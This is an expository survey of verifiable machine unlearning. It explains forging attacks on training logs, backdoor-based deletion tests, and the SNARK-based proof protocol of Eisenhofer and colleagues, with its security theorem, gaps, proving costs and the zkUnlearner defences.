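# Verifiable machine unlearning: cryptographic proofs that a model forgot data

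## Why inspecting a model cannot show that data were deleted

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. In verifiable machine unlearning, the provider, which holds the data and trains the model, must also prove to people who do not trust it that it carried out the deletion. Researchers have worked on cryptographic proofs of this kind since about 2022, drawing on verifiable computation, the study of how to check someone else's calculation without repeating it.

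In the usual case, a user uploads personal data to a service and later asks the company to delete a record that it has already used in training. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay on several grounds, including withdrawn consent. The article does not mention trained models, but unlearning researchers commonly interpret the right as covering them, because models can memorise their training data.

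Removing a row from a database is easy, but removing it from a model can mean paying for the whole training run again, and the new model may be worse than the old one. A provider can avoid both problems by only pretending to delete the data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the drop in performance on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After they deleted a random tenth of the training data and retrained, an image network's F1 score on test data fell from 85.3 to 83.1 out of 100. When they instead split the data into five pieces with uneven mixes of classes and deleted one piece, the score fell from 85.4 to 65.2.

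### Three ways to remove a record

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step the provider takes a small group of records, a minibatch, and measures the model's error on it, the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one pass through the data is an epoch. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, write the finished model as its random starting point plus every update along the way:

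$$\theta_m = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d\in D}\Delta_{e,d}$$

Here $\Delta_{e,d}$ is the update from record $d$ in epoch $e$.

Exact unlearning gives the model one would have got by training without the data. Since training involves chance, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, state the condition in terms of probability: the unlearned model must follow the same distribution as a model freshly trained on the retained records. Retraining meets it by construction. For a deleted record $d^*$,

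$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d\in D\setminus\{d^*\}}\Delta_{e,d}$$

and the provider computes every $\Delta$ afresh.

Approximate unlearning is a cheaper update that reduces the data's influence without a guarantee of removing all of it. In amnesiac unlearning the provider stores the updates that came from each record and later subtracts those of the deleted one:

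$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e=1}^{E}\Delta_{e,d^*}$$

Optimization-based unlearning needs no stored updates. The provider runs training backwards on the record for $\hat{E}$ rounds, raising the loss on it where training had lowered it:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e=1}^{\hat{E}}\Delta_{e,d^*}, \qquad \Delta_{e,d^*} = -\hat{\eta}\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(d^*_x), d^*_y)$$

where $\hat{\eta}$ sets the step size, $f_\theta(d^*_x)$ is the model's current prediction for the record and $d^*_y$ is the record's label.

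The results of these shortcuts can differ from retraining even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and gradient $(wx-y)x$. It starts at $w=1$ with step size 0.1 and trains on record $a$ ($x=1$, $y=3$), then record $b$ ($x=2$, $y=4$). Record $a$ moves $w$ to 1.2, and $b$ moves it to 1.52. If $a$ is then deleted, retraining on $b$ alone gives 1.4. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the 0.2 that came from $a$ and gives 1.32, while one loss-raising step on $a$ gives 1.372. Neither gives 1.4, because the provider computed $b$'s update at $w=1.2$, which the model reached only by training on $a$. Subtracting $a$'s own step leaves its effect on $b$'s update in place, and a loss-raising step from 1.52 does not reverse the original training steps either. In a real network, every update after a record is used carries some of this effect.

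### Forged training histories

Looking for traces of a record in the new model cannot show that the record was deleted, because a training step reveals little about the data behind it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls only which clean records reach the model and when. To first order in the step size, the effect of an epoch is a sum of gradients, so the order does not matter. The second-order term does depend on the order, and the attacker exploits it. Regrouping records by their loss cut a CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy from 90.5% to around 30%. In another attack, training on natural images whose combined gradient resembled that of doctored ones taught a network to respond to a hidden trigger that appeared nowhere in its training data. This attack had a 91% success rate when the attacker could see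 the model and 68% when the attacker could not.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a provider could fake a deletion by forging, which means reaching the same or nearly the same model from different data. Suppose the provider kept a training log that pairs each checkpoint (the parameters after a step) with the minibatch for the next step. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded checkpoint. Some tolerance is usually necessary because processors round differently.

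For each step whose minibatch contained the record, the forger assembles $M$ random minibatches from other records and computes the step that each would cause. The forger then replaces the logged minibatch with the one whose step ends closest to the recorded checkpoint. The checkpoints don't change, so the "unlearned" model is the old model, but the log now lists only minibatches without the record. Forging the log for one record over $N$ epochs takes about $NM$ gradient computations.

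A perfect forgery is possible in the one-parameter model. At $w=1$, records $a$ and $b$ have gradients −2 and −4, which average −3. Two other records, $c$ ($x=3$, $y=4$) and $d$ ($x=1$, $y=4$), each have gradient −3. Either minibatch moves $w$ from 1 to 1.3, so nobody who sees only those two values can tell which one the provider used. At $w=1.3$ the average gradients are −2.25 for $a$ and $b$ and −1.5 for $c$ and $d$, so the forger needs a new substitute for the next step. The forger also has only one number to match here, while a real network has thousands or billions.

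Large minibatches make forging easier. A minibatch's step is an average over its $b$ records. If the steps from single records have total variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that the average falls further than $\varepsilon$ from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. As $b$ grows, nearly all minibatches produce nearly the same step, and random search soon finds a match. Forging is therefore easiest where any one record mattered least, which makes it somewhat less harmful to the user. Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet5, a small image network, with MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With minibatches of 1,000, the error was about $10^{-6}$ in each of 100 trials. When the forger could draw on only 1,000 images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

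In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared forging errors with the numerical noise from honest recomputation. For the same network and minibatch size, this noise was about $10^{-8}$ on one graphics processor and $10^{-7}$ between two models of processor, so an error of $10^{-6}$ would stand out. When a forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the error exceeded honest noise by at least four orders of magnitude at ordinary precision. When the forger had to replace a single record, the gap ranged from one order of magnitude to nearly five, and at the coarsest number format it sometimes disappeared. A verifier with a well-chosen tolerance would catch most of these forgeries, but choosing one is difficult because honest noise itself reached $10^{-6}$ in one cross-processor setting.

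Exact forgeries are harder still. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, two different single records with ordinary class labels never share a gradient, although larger minibatches can. For example, a minibatch of 32 images of digits has infinitely many exact substitutes in a network with eight hidden units, but no one knows an efficient way to find substitutes that are valid images, with whole-number pixel values in the permitted range. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) use geometry to reach a compatible result. Under smoothness assumptions, the volume of data points that match a given gradient within $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a record and $r<d$ counts certain directions in which the gradient barely changes. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor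 could look for with statistical tests.

These rebuttals weaken forging as an attack on logs, but they don't help a user who has only the finished model, because each works only if the verifier can see the minibatches.

### Tests with planted backdoors

A user without a log can still query the model. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed that a few privacy-minded users mark their data in advance. Each changes four pixels in their images and gives the images a false label they choose. A model trained on these images learns to output that label whenever the four pixels appear. This is called a backdoor. After requesting deletion, the user submits new marked images, counts how often the model returns the false label, and runs a statistical test on the count. More queries make the result more certain.

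This test works very well against a provider that skips the deletion. Zhang and colleagues ran it with 30 queries. On CIFAR-10, a model whose provider had deleted nothing returned the planted label 93% of the time, compared with roughly 10% by chance. The user would therefore expect to see the planted label about 28 times, compared with three if the provider had deleted the data. The test also caught a provider that patched its old log using the method of Thudi and colleagues.

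Recomputing the training log did not catch a provider that really retrained, but on minibatches of its own choosing. The provider draws minibatches from the full dataset and replaces any deleted record with the nearest remaining record of the same class. Every step is a real training step on permitted data, so recomputing the log shows an error of exactly zero, and even the strictest tolerance would not expose the provider. The backdoor disappears too, because the provider would replace a marked image that the user had falsely labelled "3" with an unmarked image of a real 3.

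| Chance that the backdoor test accepts the deletion claim | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴² | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Forged log | 5.5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Honest retraining | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Retraining on chosen look-alikes | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the provider keeps the information in the deleted data while passing every check, but their measurements support a weaker claim. After a random deletion on CIFAR-10, the look-alike model scored 82 to 84 on the deleted images, depending on how the provider picked substitutes, and the honestly retrained model scored 83.6. The provider did gain general accuracy in the lopsided case, where the better way of picking substitutes raised the test score from 65.2 to 76.5. The provider therefore benefited from breaking the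 rule that minibatches be random, but it is less clear whether the user lost anything.

The user must also have planted the mark before training, so someone who uploaded ordinary photographs years ago has nothing to query for. That person can turn to membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a given record was in the training set. In the same experiments, before any deletion, it scored 72.6 on the CIFAR-10 model, where 50 is guessing, but only 50.6 on the MNIST model. A provider that had deleted nothing from the MNIST model would therefore have passed the test. Xue and colleagues add that a model can pass one such criterion and fail another, so a provider can choose which result to publish.

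### What an auditor can check instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well-defined only at the level of the algorithm, and that the only claim an auditor can check is that the provider ran a particular procedure. Their general theorem assumes that the provider can choose its minibatch size and draw unlimited fresh data, and it shows that forgeable datasets exist, not that any given company has one. But if the same parameters can arise with and without a record, someone who has only the parameters cannot prove that the record was absent from training. The parameters can still provide evidence that a provider failed to delete data, as in the backdoor test.

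The same paper also says that forging invalidates approximate unlearning, but this goes too far. Closeness to a retrained model is poor evidence of deletion when the provider may be lying, but an honest provider can still aim for it. The paper itself accepts that methods with a mathematical guarantee keep that guarantee, as long as someone verifies that the guaranteed algorithm ran.

Proof that a procedure ran is also not enough on its own, because it does not show who chose the inputs. Thudi and colleagues concede that a provider could first find forged minibatches and then compute honestly on them, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) models this possibility as a formal game. Auditing the procedure is still more promising than inspecting the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this approach in a scheme where the provider uses standard cryptographic techniques to prove that it ran an agreed unlearning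 procedure and that the record is gone from its dataset.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Since there are more inputs than outputs, some inputs must share a hash. The function is collision-resistant if no one with realistic computing power can find two such inputs, except with negligible probability. Here the hash lets a user hold a fingerprint of a dataset far too large to send.

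A commitment is a short value that fixes a dataset or model so that its owner cannot swap it later. A collision-resistant hash can serve as one, because a provider would have to find a collision to open it to different data. The provider publishes a commitment after each change to the model, and all later claims refer to that commitment.

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof, checkable without repeating the work, that someone did a stated computation correctly. The prover starts from a public statement, such as "this unlearning procedure leads from the old commitment to the new one", and a witness, the data that make it true. The provider's witness is the dataset and the parameters. A secure SNARK has three properties:

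- Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier, so a provider that did delete the record can always show it.
- Soundness means that no efficient prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. It rules out a proof for an update that the provider did not compute as agreed.
- Knowledge soundness means that whoever produces an accepted proof must actually possess a witness. Formally, an efficient algorithm could extract the witness from the prover. The provider's claims need this because hashes have collisions: some dataset that fits a given commitment may well exist without anyone knowing it, and the user wants assurance about the data that the provider really holds.

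Some SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider answer one user's deletion request without exposing other users' records or the provider's model.

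## The protocol and what its security theorem proves

Eisenhofer and colleagues published their scheme in April 2025 at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure machine learning. They assume that the provider is malicious and develop their design by working out why three simpler schemes fail.

### Three simpler schemes

The user needs proof that the provider ran the agreed unlearning algorithm and removed the record. If the provider shared the whole dataset, the trained parameters and the random seeds, the user could retrain the model and compare results, but forging defeats this check.

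If the provider instead proves a single run of that algorithm, the proof covers the step from the old model to the new one, but not how the old model was trained. A provider that would fake a deletion might also have cheated during training, although researchers who evaluate unlearning methods usually assume that training was honest. The provider could have trained on a second, undeclared copy of the record, which would stay in the model after the declared copy was removed. The user must therefore be able to verify the model's whole history, including its training.

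If the provider proved each training and unlearning step separately, it could delete a record in round 5 with a valid proof, then train on the same record in round 6 with another valid proof. To prevent this, the protocol needs to track past deletions.

### The agreed functions

Before the protocol starts, the provider and the users agree on three functions, which Eisenhofer and colleagues call admissible functions:

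- The initialization function $f_I$ takes public settings and produces a starting model and a starting state.
- The training function $f_T$ takes the current state and a set of new records, and produces a new state and model.
- The unlearning function $f_U$ takes the current state and a set of records to delete, and also produces a new state and model.

The state holds whatever the functions need from one round to the next. For retraining, it includes the training dataset, and for amnesiac unlearning, it includes the current model and the stored updates.

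All three functions are deterministic. When training needs randomness, the provider derives it from a seed in the public settings. A fixed seed limits the provider's freedom to pick convenient minibatches only if someone else picked the seed. The framework lets either the provider or an outside party run the setup, and a provider that already held the data could try many seeds before choosing one. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the scheme with SGD on one record at a time, so *zkUnlearner* is too narrow in describing it as working only when every training step uses the full dataset. However, the scheme does lack a specific defence against chosen minibatches.

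The functions also define a "conceptual dataset", the list of records that count as the model's training data. If $D_i^+$ is the set of records added in round $i$ and $U_i^+$ the set deleted, the list changes as follows:

$$D_i = D_{i-1}\cup D_i^+ \ \text{(training)}, \qquad D_i = D_{i-1}\setminus U_i^+ \ \text{(unlearning)}$$

This tracks which records are on the list, and it works the same way whatever $f_U$ does to the parameters. After approximate unlearning, a record can be off the list while some of its influence remains in the model.

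### One round of the protocol

At the start of a round, users send requests to add or delete data. The provider joins each data point to the user's identifier to form a data record, and it collects the requests into batches. It then either trains on the new records or unlearns the deleted ones. It also keeps two lists of hashes, one for the current training records and one for all records deleted so far. At the end of the round it publishes a commitment with four parts:

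$$\text{com}_i = (h_{\text{state}},\ h_{\text{model}},\ h_D,\ h_U)$$

The provider publishes a commitment consisting of hashes of the state, the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It also publishes a SNARK proof that links this commitment to the previous one. After an unlearning round, it sends each user who requested a deletion a proof of non-membership, which shows that the user's record is not in the training list.

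A SNARK covers a computation written as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations. In an unlearning round the public inputs are the old and new hashes. The private inputs are the old state, the old list of training hashes and the records to delete. The provider can produce a valid proof only if the private inputs pass these checks:

1. The list of training hashes matches the $h_D$ published in the previous round, so the provider cannot start from a different dataset.
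2. The provider hashes the records to delete, removes those hashes from the training list and appends them to the deleted list. The results match the new $h_D$ and $h_U$.
3. The old state matches the old $h_{\text{state}}$.
4. Running $f_U$ on that state and those records gives a state and a model that match the new commitment.

In a training round, the private inputs are the old state, the list of deleted hashes and the new records. The checks are similar, with one important addition:

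1. The list of deleted hashes matches the $h_U$ published in the previous round.
2. Appending the new records' hashes to the training list gives the new $h_D$.
3. The value $h_U$ has not changed, so the provider cannot shorten the deleted list while training.
4. None of the new records' hashes is in the deleted list.
5. The old state matches its hash, and running $f_T$ gives the committed new state and model.

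The comparison with the deleted list supplies the memory that separate proofs for each step lack.

### A hash chain with three deleted records

The provider summarises each list with a hash chain, which hashes every entry together with the hash of all earlier entries. Suppose that three users delete records $a$, $b$ and $c$, in that order, in one round. Let $h_a$, $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the hashes of the records, including the users' identifiers, and let $\Psi_0$ be a fixed starting value. The provider computes

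$$\Psi_1 = H(\Psi_0, h_a), \qquad \Psi_2 = H(\Psi_1, h_b), \qquad \Psi_3 = H(\Psi_2, h_c)$$

and publishes $\Psi_3$ as $h_U$.

The user who owns $b$ receives $\Psi_1$ and $h_c$. She computes $h_b$ from her own record, then $H(H(\Psi_1,h_b),h_c)$, and compares the result with the published $h_U$. If the provider had left $b$ off the deleted list, it would have to find different inputs with the same hash to make her check succeed. Her check directly verifies only that $b$ is in the deleted list, but it follows that $b$ is not in the training list, because the SNARK proofs ensure that the two lists don't overlap.

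*zkUnlearner* lists the length of this proof as a drawback, since the proof contains one hash for every later entry in the deleted list. But the user checks her proof against the commitment from the round in which the provider deleted her record, so the only later entries are those from the same batch. The growing list makes more work for the provider, who must feed the complete list into the circuit and hash it again in every training round.

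If the provider tries to train on $b$ again in the next round, it cannot produce a valid training proof. It must supply a deleted list that matches $h_U$. The true list contains $h_b$, so $b$ fails the comparison. If the provider drops $h_b$ from the list, the chain ends in a different value, which no longer matches $h_U$.

The provider can still train on the same photograph, with a valid proof, if it returns under another user's identifier. The provider hashes the identifier together with the data point, so the new record's hash differs from $h_b$ and passes the comparison. The training circuit doesn't check whether the second user exists or agreed to anything. In a March 2023 version of their paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues called such entries "Sybil data-records", after the usual term for fake identities. They placed them outside the scope of the scheme and raised the idea of a transparency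 log, a public record that its operator can only add to. A provider could also keep the owner's identifier and change one pixel, because the protocol blocks only exact copies.

Removing the identifiers would create a different problem, because two users may hold the same data. If the protocol compared only the data, one user's deletion would prevent the other from contributing it. The first user might still detect the influence of "her" data in the model afterwards, although the provider had done nothing wrong.

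The protocol also has no way to remove an entry from the deleted list, although Eisenhofer and colleagues' stated requirement makes an exception for a user who explicitly asks to have a record restored. A forged deletion request could therefore permanently exclude a record. The 2023 version assumes that the provider authenticates users by a separate, standard method.

### The security game and the theorem

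Cryptographers often define security as a game that no efficient adversary can win with more than negligible probability. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' game, the adversary plays the provider and chooses which records to add and delete. It outputs the commitments and proofs for rounds 0 to $\ell$, along with a record $(u,d)$ from user $u$ and a proof of non-membership for that record in round $k$.

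The commitments are only hashes, so the game also needs a way to establish which data the adversary used. An extractor, an algorithm that runs on the same inputs and random choices as the adversary, outputs the datasets $D_0,\dots,D_\ell$. The adversary wins if every dataset matches its commitment, every proof verifies, and

$$(u,d)\in D_{k-1}\setminus D_k, \qquad (u,d)\in D_\ell, \qquad k<\ell$$

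In other words, the adversary must prove that it deleted a record in round $k$ and still have that record in the training list in round $\ell$. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary, there is an extractor for which

$$\Pr[\text{adversary wins}] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the underlying cryptography is to break. A negligible function shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $\lambda$. The adversary may also have extra information from other cryptographic systems, as long as it is harmless.

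Theorem 2 of the paper states that the protocol is secure if the hash function is collision-resistant and the SNARK is secure. The proof supposes that an adversary wins and derives a contradiction:

1. By knowledge soundness, an extractor can recover the private inputs behind each valid proof, including the records added or deleted in each round. The training list starts empty, so these inputs determine every $D_i$.
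2. Since the functions are deterministic, anyone with these inputs can recompute every state and model. The results must match the commitments, because a different state, model or dataset with the same hash would be a collision.
3. The proof of non-membership verifies in round $k$, so $(u,d)$ is in the deleted list in that round. Training rounds leave this list unchanged and unlearning rounds only append to it. The record is therefore still in the deleted list in round $\ell$.
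4. The training list and the deleted list never overlap. Both start empty, a training round adds only records that are not in the deleted list, and an unlearning round moves records from one list to the other. So $(u,d)$ cannot be in $D_\ell$, which contradicts the assumption that the adversary won.

The adversary could escape this argument only by forging a SNARK proof or finding a hash collision, and both have negligible probability.

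By Theorem 1, an honest provider's proofs verify except with negligible probability. The exception occurs if a new record happens to have the same hash as a deleted one, which would prevent the provider from proving its training round.

The security proof also relies on the initialization circuit to prove that the provider ran $f_I$. The text describes the circuit this way, but in the published pseudocode it only compares hashes and never runs $f_I$. A provider could therefore start from a state of its own choosing. With retraining, where the state includes the dataset, it could hide records there that would enter every later model without ever appearing in the training list. Because $f_I$ is deterministic and its settings are public, users can detect this by running it themselves and comparing the result with the first commitment.

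### An unlearning function that does nothing

The game's winning condition concerns lists of records, not the model. Theorem 2 also holds for any three functions with the right inputs and outputs, so it would hold even if the parties agreed on an "unlearning" function that returns the old state and model unchanged.

The provider could still pass every check in the unlearning circuit. It would start from the committed training list, move the record's hash to the deleted list, run $f_U$ as agreed, and commit to the result, which is the old model. The user would receive a valid proof of non-membership, and no adversary could win the game by adding the record back. The theorem would show that the provider had run the agreed function and permanently removed the record from the training list, but the model would keep everything it had learned from the record.

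The one-parameter model from the previous section shows the range of outcomes. After training on $a$ and then $b$, the parameter was 1.52. For the deletion of $a$, the four possible functions give these results:

| Agreed unlearning function | Parameter after deleting $a$ | Training list | Valid proof possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.4 | $\{b\}$ | Yes |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 1.32 | $\{b\}$ | Yes |
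| One loss-raising step | 1.372 | $\{b\}$ | Yes |
| No change | 1.52 | $\{b\}$ | Yes |

Eisenhofer and colleagues respond that the parties must agree on functions that are "semantically meaningful and relevant to the context of the application". They compare this to TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A browser and a website first agree on a set of encryption methods, and the connection is only as secure as the set they choose.

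This division is reasonable because it lets one theorem cover many unlearning methods, including future ones. But the theorem sets no standard that $f_U$ must meet, whereas cryptographers can reject an encryption method that doesn't meet a precise definition of security. Exact unlearning would supply such a standard, and if the agreed function is retraining, a valid proof does link the new model to the remaining records. Choosing an approximate method requires expert judgement about how much influence the deleted records may still have, which most users requesting a deletion cannot supply.

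### Who must keep checking

A user's proof of non-membership covers only the round in which the provider deleted her record. Her protection in later rounds depends on someone verifying each new SNARK proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues write in one passage that users who requested a deletion must verify future updates themselves, but elsewhere that a majority of honest users is enough, so a user can leave once she has confirmed her deletion.

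In principle, one honest user who checks every round might be enough, because anyone else can confirm that a proof is invalid. But the other users still have to learn about the invalid proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need a way to report invalid proofs and penalise the provider, but the protocol does not include one.

The theorem also assumes that all users see the same commitments. The game has only one sequence of commitments, so the theorem does not cover a provider that shows $b$'s owner a history in which it deleted $b$ and everyone else a history in which it did not. Each history could have valid proofs. A public log of commitments would let users detect that the histories differ.

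A trusted auditor could take over most of this work by verifying the training and unlearning proofs and sharing the results. Each user would still check her own proof of non-membership, which takes little effort. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest using another cloud company with no reason to collude with the provider, or several independent auditors. They cite Meta's 2023 announcement that it would outsource a similar check on WhatsApp users' encryption keys to a third party. Using an auditor makes the scheme more practical but brings back some of the trust that the cryptography was meant to replace.

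### Privacy without a formal definition

Theorem 2 covers cheating by the provider, but not what users can learn about one another. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to future work and argue informally that the protocol provides it. Users see only hashes and SNARK proofs. A zero-knowledge SNARK hides the private inputs, and the hashes hide the records if the hashes look random and there are too many possible records to guess.

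The last condition can fail. In the example above, the owner of $b$ receives $h_c$. If $c$ is a form with ten yes-or-no answers, and she knows the other user's identifier, she can hash all 1,024 possible forms and find the match. *zkUnlearner* describes a wider leak, in which everyone sees the hashes and positions of the deleted records. But the public commitment in the SaTML protocol contains only the final value of the chain, so this leak is limited to users who receive a path through the chain. All users learn whether a round was for training or unlearning, because they need to know which check to run.

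The retrained model can leak data too, even if the proofs reveal nothing. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with medians. Suppose three people contribute the values 2, 5 and 9, and the provider publishes the median, 5. Alice, who contributed 9, deletes her record. If the provider takes the lower middle value when the count is even, the new median is 2. Alice has learned another person's value, although the provider recomputed the median honestly and could prove it.

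Cohen and colleagues also prove a much stronger result for a task they constructed. Without deletions, an algorithm can solve the task with differential privacy, a guarantee that its output depends very little on any one record. With perfect retraining after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the successive outputs. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. Exact unlearning therefore does not guarantee privacy for the people whose data remain, although the task is artificial and ordinary neural networks may not leak as much.

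Garg and colleagues proposed a strict definition of private deletion in 2020, which requires everything that other people see to look as if the user had never contributed. Cohen and colleagues point out that this rules out even publishing an exact sum. A weaker definition by Gao and colleagues from 2022 lets others see that a deletion happened, but not which of two records the user deleted. It also rules out exact sums. Cohen and colleagues instead propose that an attacker who requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the original model and the deleted values already reveal.

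The game in Theorem 2 includes none of these conditions. In *FHorgEt*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) argue that a security model for unlearning should cover the confidentiality of users' data throughout training, use and deletion. They propose a system in which several servers, at least one of which must be honest, compute on encrypted data.

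## What the proofs cost and how a provider could still cheat

Theorem 2 applies to models of any size, but the provider has to compute a proof in every round, and proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more computation than doing it. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured this extra computation on models small enough to train almost instantly.

### Proving times for small models

The tests used Spartan, a proof system that needs no trusted setup. Some other SNARKs start from secret random values, and anyone who kept those values could prove false statements, so users have to trust whoever generated them. The tests ran on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 256 GB of memory.

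The main test used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The provider trained on 100 synthetic records with ten features each, for three epochs and one record at a time, and then deleted ten records. Proving the training took about four and a half minutes whichever unlearning method the provider planned to use, and verifying that proof took about a minute and a half. The proofs of unlearning differed much more:

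| | Retraining | Amnesiac | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the circuit | 8,102,288 | 616,005 | 919,456 |
| Time to prove unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Time to verify the proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

A constraint is an equation in which one weighted sum of the variables, multiplied by another, equals a third. In the one-parameter model, a training step needs two of them:

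$$p = w\cdot x, \qquad q = (p-y)\cdot x$$

The new parameter, $w-0.1q$, is a weighted sum, so it needs no further multiplication between variables. For record $a$ at $w=1$, this gives $p=1$, $q=-2$ and a new parameter of 1.2, as before.

With ten features, a step takes about 20 multiplications, so the 300 steps of training take about 6,000, but the training circuit has about eight million constraints. Much of the difference arises because Spartan calculates with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the provider must represent fractions with a fixed number of digits, and rounding them takes extra constraints. The circuit also has to hash the records, the state and the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose Poseidon, a hash function designed for such circuits, because common ones such as SHA are much slower in them.

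Hashing also explains why amnesiac unlearning takes longer to prove than the optimization-based method, although it has a third fewer constraints. Subtracting stored updates is easy, but the provider must also prove that they are the same updates it stored during training. The circuit therefore hashes the old state, which includes the stored updates, and compares the result with the last commitment. The hashing constraints involve more variables, so the amnesiac circuit has about 20 non-zero coefficients per constraint, compared with eight for the optimization-based circuit, and Spartan has to process all of them. With the optimization-based method, the provider instead computes 30 new steps from the current model, which takes less time to prove than the authenticity of the stored updates.

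Retraining, the only exact method of the three, took more than five times as long to prove as the optimization-based method. A provider that wants faster proofs therefore has a reason to propose a weaker unlearning function.

Proving time rises quickly with the size of the model. Proving the training of a neural network took 9 minutes 50 seconds with two hidden neurons and 24 minutes 16 seconds with four. The larger network has only about 50 parameters. For linear regression, proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data, from 2 minutes 22 seconds for 600 feature values to 13 minutes 36 seconds for 3,324.

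Another variant of Spartan cuts verification to under a second, which would help users or auditors who have to check every round. But proving the training then takes about 34 minutes, and each user must first spend about eight minutes on a one-time preparation. Eisenhofer and colleagues also suggest skipping the proof of training when an organisation collects data only once, as in a medical study, and participants trust the initial training. Without that proof, a provider could again train on an undeclared second copy of a record.

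### Choosing minibatches after a deletion

A valid proof of retraining shows that the provider used only permitted records, but a provider that chooses its own minibatches can still steer the new model towards the old one. In the formal game from *zkUnlearner*, the provider wins if it finds a minibatch $\tilde d$ of retained records that has nearly the same gradient as some minibatch $d$ containing a deleted record:

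$$\|\nabla L(w,d)-\nabla L(w,\tilde d)\| < \varepsilon$$

The paper proposes a new way of proving deletion and two defences against forging.

To prove deletion, the provider commits once to the full dataset and then, for each request, to a mask with one bit per record. A bit of 1 keeps the record and 0 deletes it. During retraining, the circuit multiplies each record's contribution by its bit:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\nabla L_i, \qquad \hat N=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

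At $w=1$, records $a$ and $b$ have gradients −2 and −4. If the mask is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the combined gradient is −4 and the parameter moves to 1.4, the same result as retraining on $b$ alone. In later rounds, the circuit takes the logical AND of the old and new masks, so a 0 can never turn back into a 1. Each user checks and signs the commitment to the mask for her own data.

Larger masks can delete individual features, such as the pixels that show a face, and a related method corrects labels. Because the masks stay hidden, other users do not learn which records the provider deleted or how many. Masking increased the number of constraints by about 1.6% for linear regression and 0.17% for a small neural network.

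The circuit also stays the same after each deletion. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, compiling a circuit took between 17 seconds and almost 49 minutes, so not having to recompile it could save considerable time. *zkUnlearner* also criticises the earlier protocol for needing a new trusted setup for each deletion. That would be true with some proof systems, but not with Spartan, which needs no trusted setup. *zkUnlearner*'s own implementation needs one because it uses a SNARK called Groth16.

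The first defence against forging is a verifiable random function, which takes a secret key and an input string and returns a random-looking number with a proof that the number came from that key and input. The provider registers its key publicly and uses the numbers to draw each minibatch. With 256 records, one of them deleted, and minibatches of ten, random sampling limits the provider to 26 minibatches per epoch, instead of a free choice among about $2.7\times10^{17}$.

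Suppose each minibatch had a one-in-a-million chance of being a successful forgery. An unrestricted search would almost certainly find one, while 26 random draws would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finding one. *zkUnlearner* leaves the real probability to future research. That probability could be high for large minibatches, because Thudi and colleagues showed that nearly all of them produce nearly the same step. Random sampling would not prevent these matches, but honest retraining would produce them too, so they are not evidence of cheating.

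### Who chooses the seed and the data order

*zkUnlearner* mistakenly claims that the earlier protocol must use the whole dataset at every step, citing a 2023 version of that protocol's paper. The SaTML version derives its randomness from a public seed, but a provider can still forge minibatches, even if an outsider picks the seed.

The seed determines which positions in the dataset go into each minibatch, but the provider may decide which record goes in which position. There are about $9\times10^{157}$ ways to order 100 new records, and the provider could search among them for a convenient one. The parties could prevent this by agreeing to sort the records by their hashes and to draw the seed only after the provider has committed to the records.

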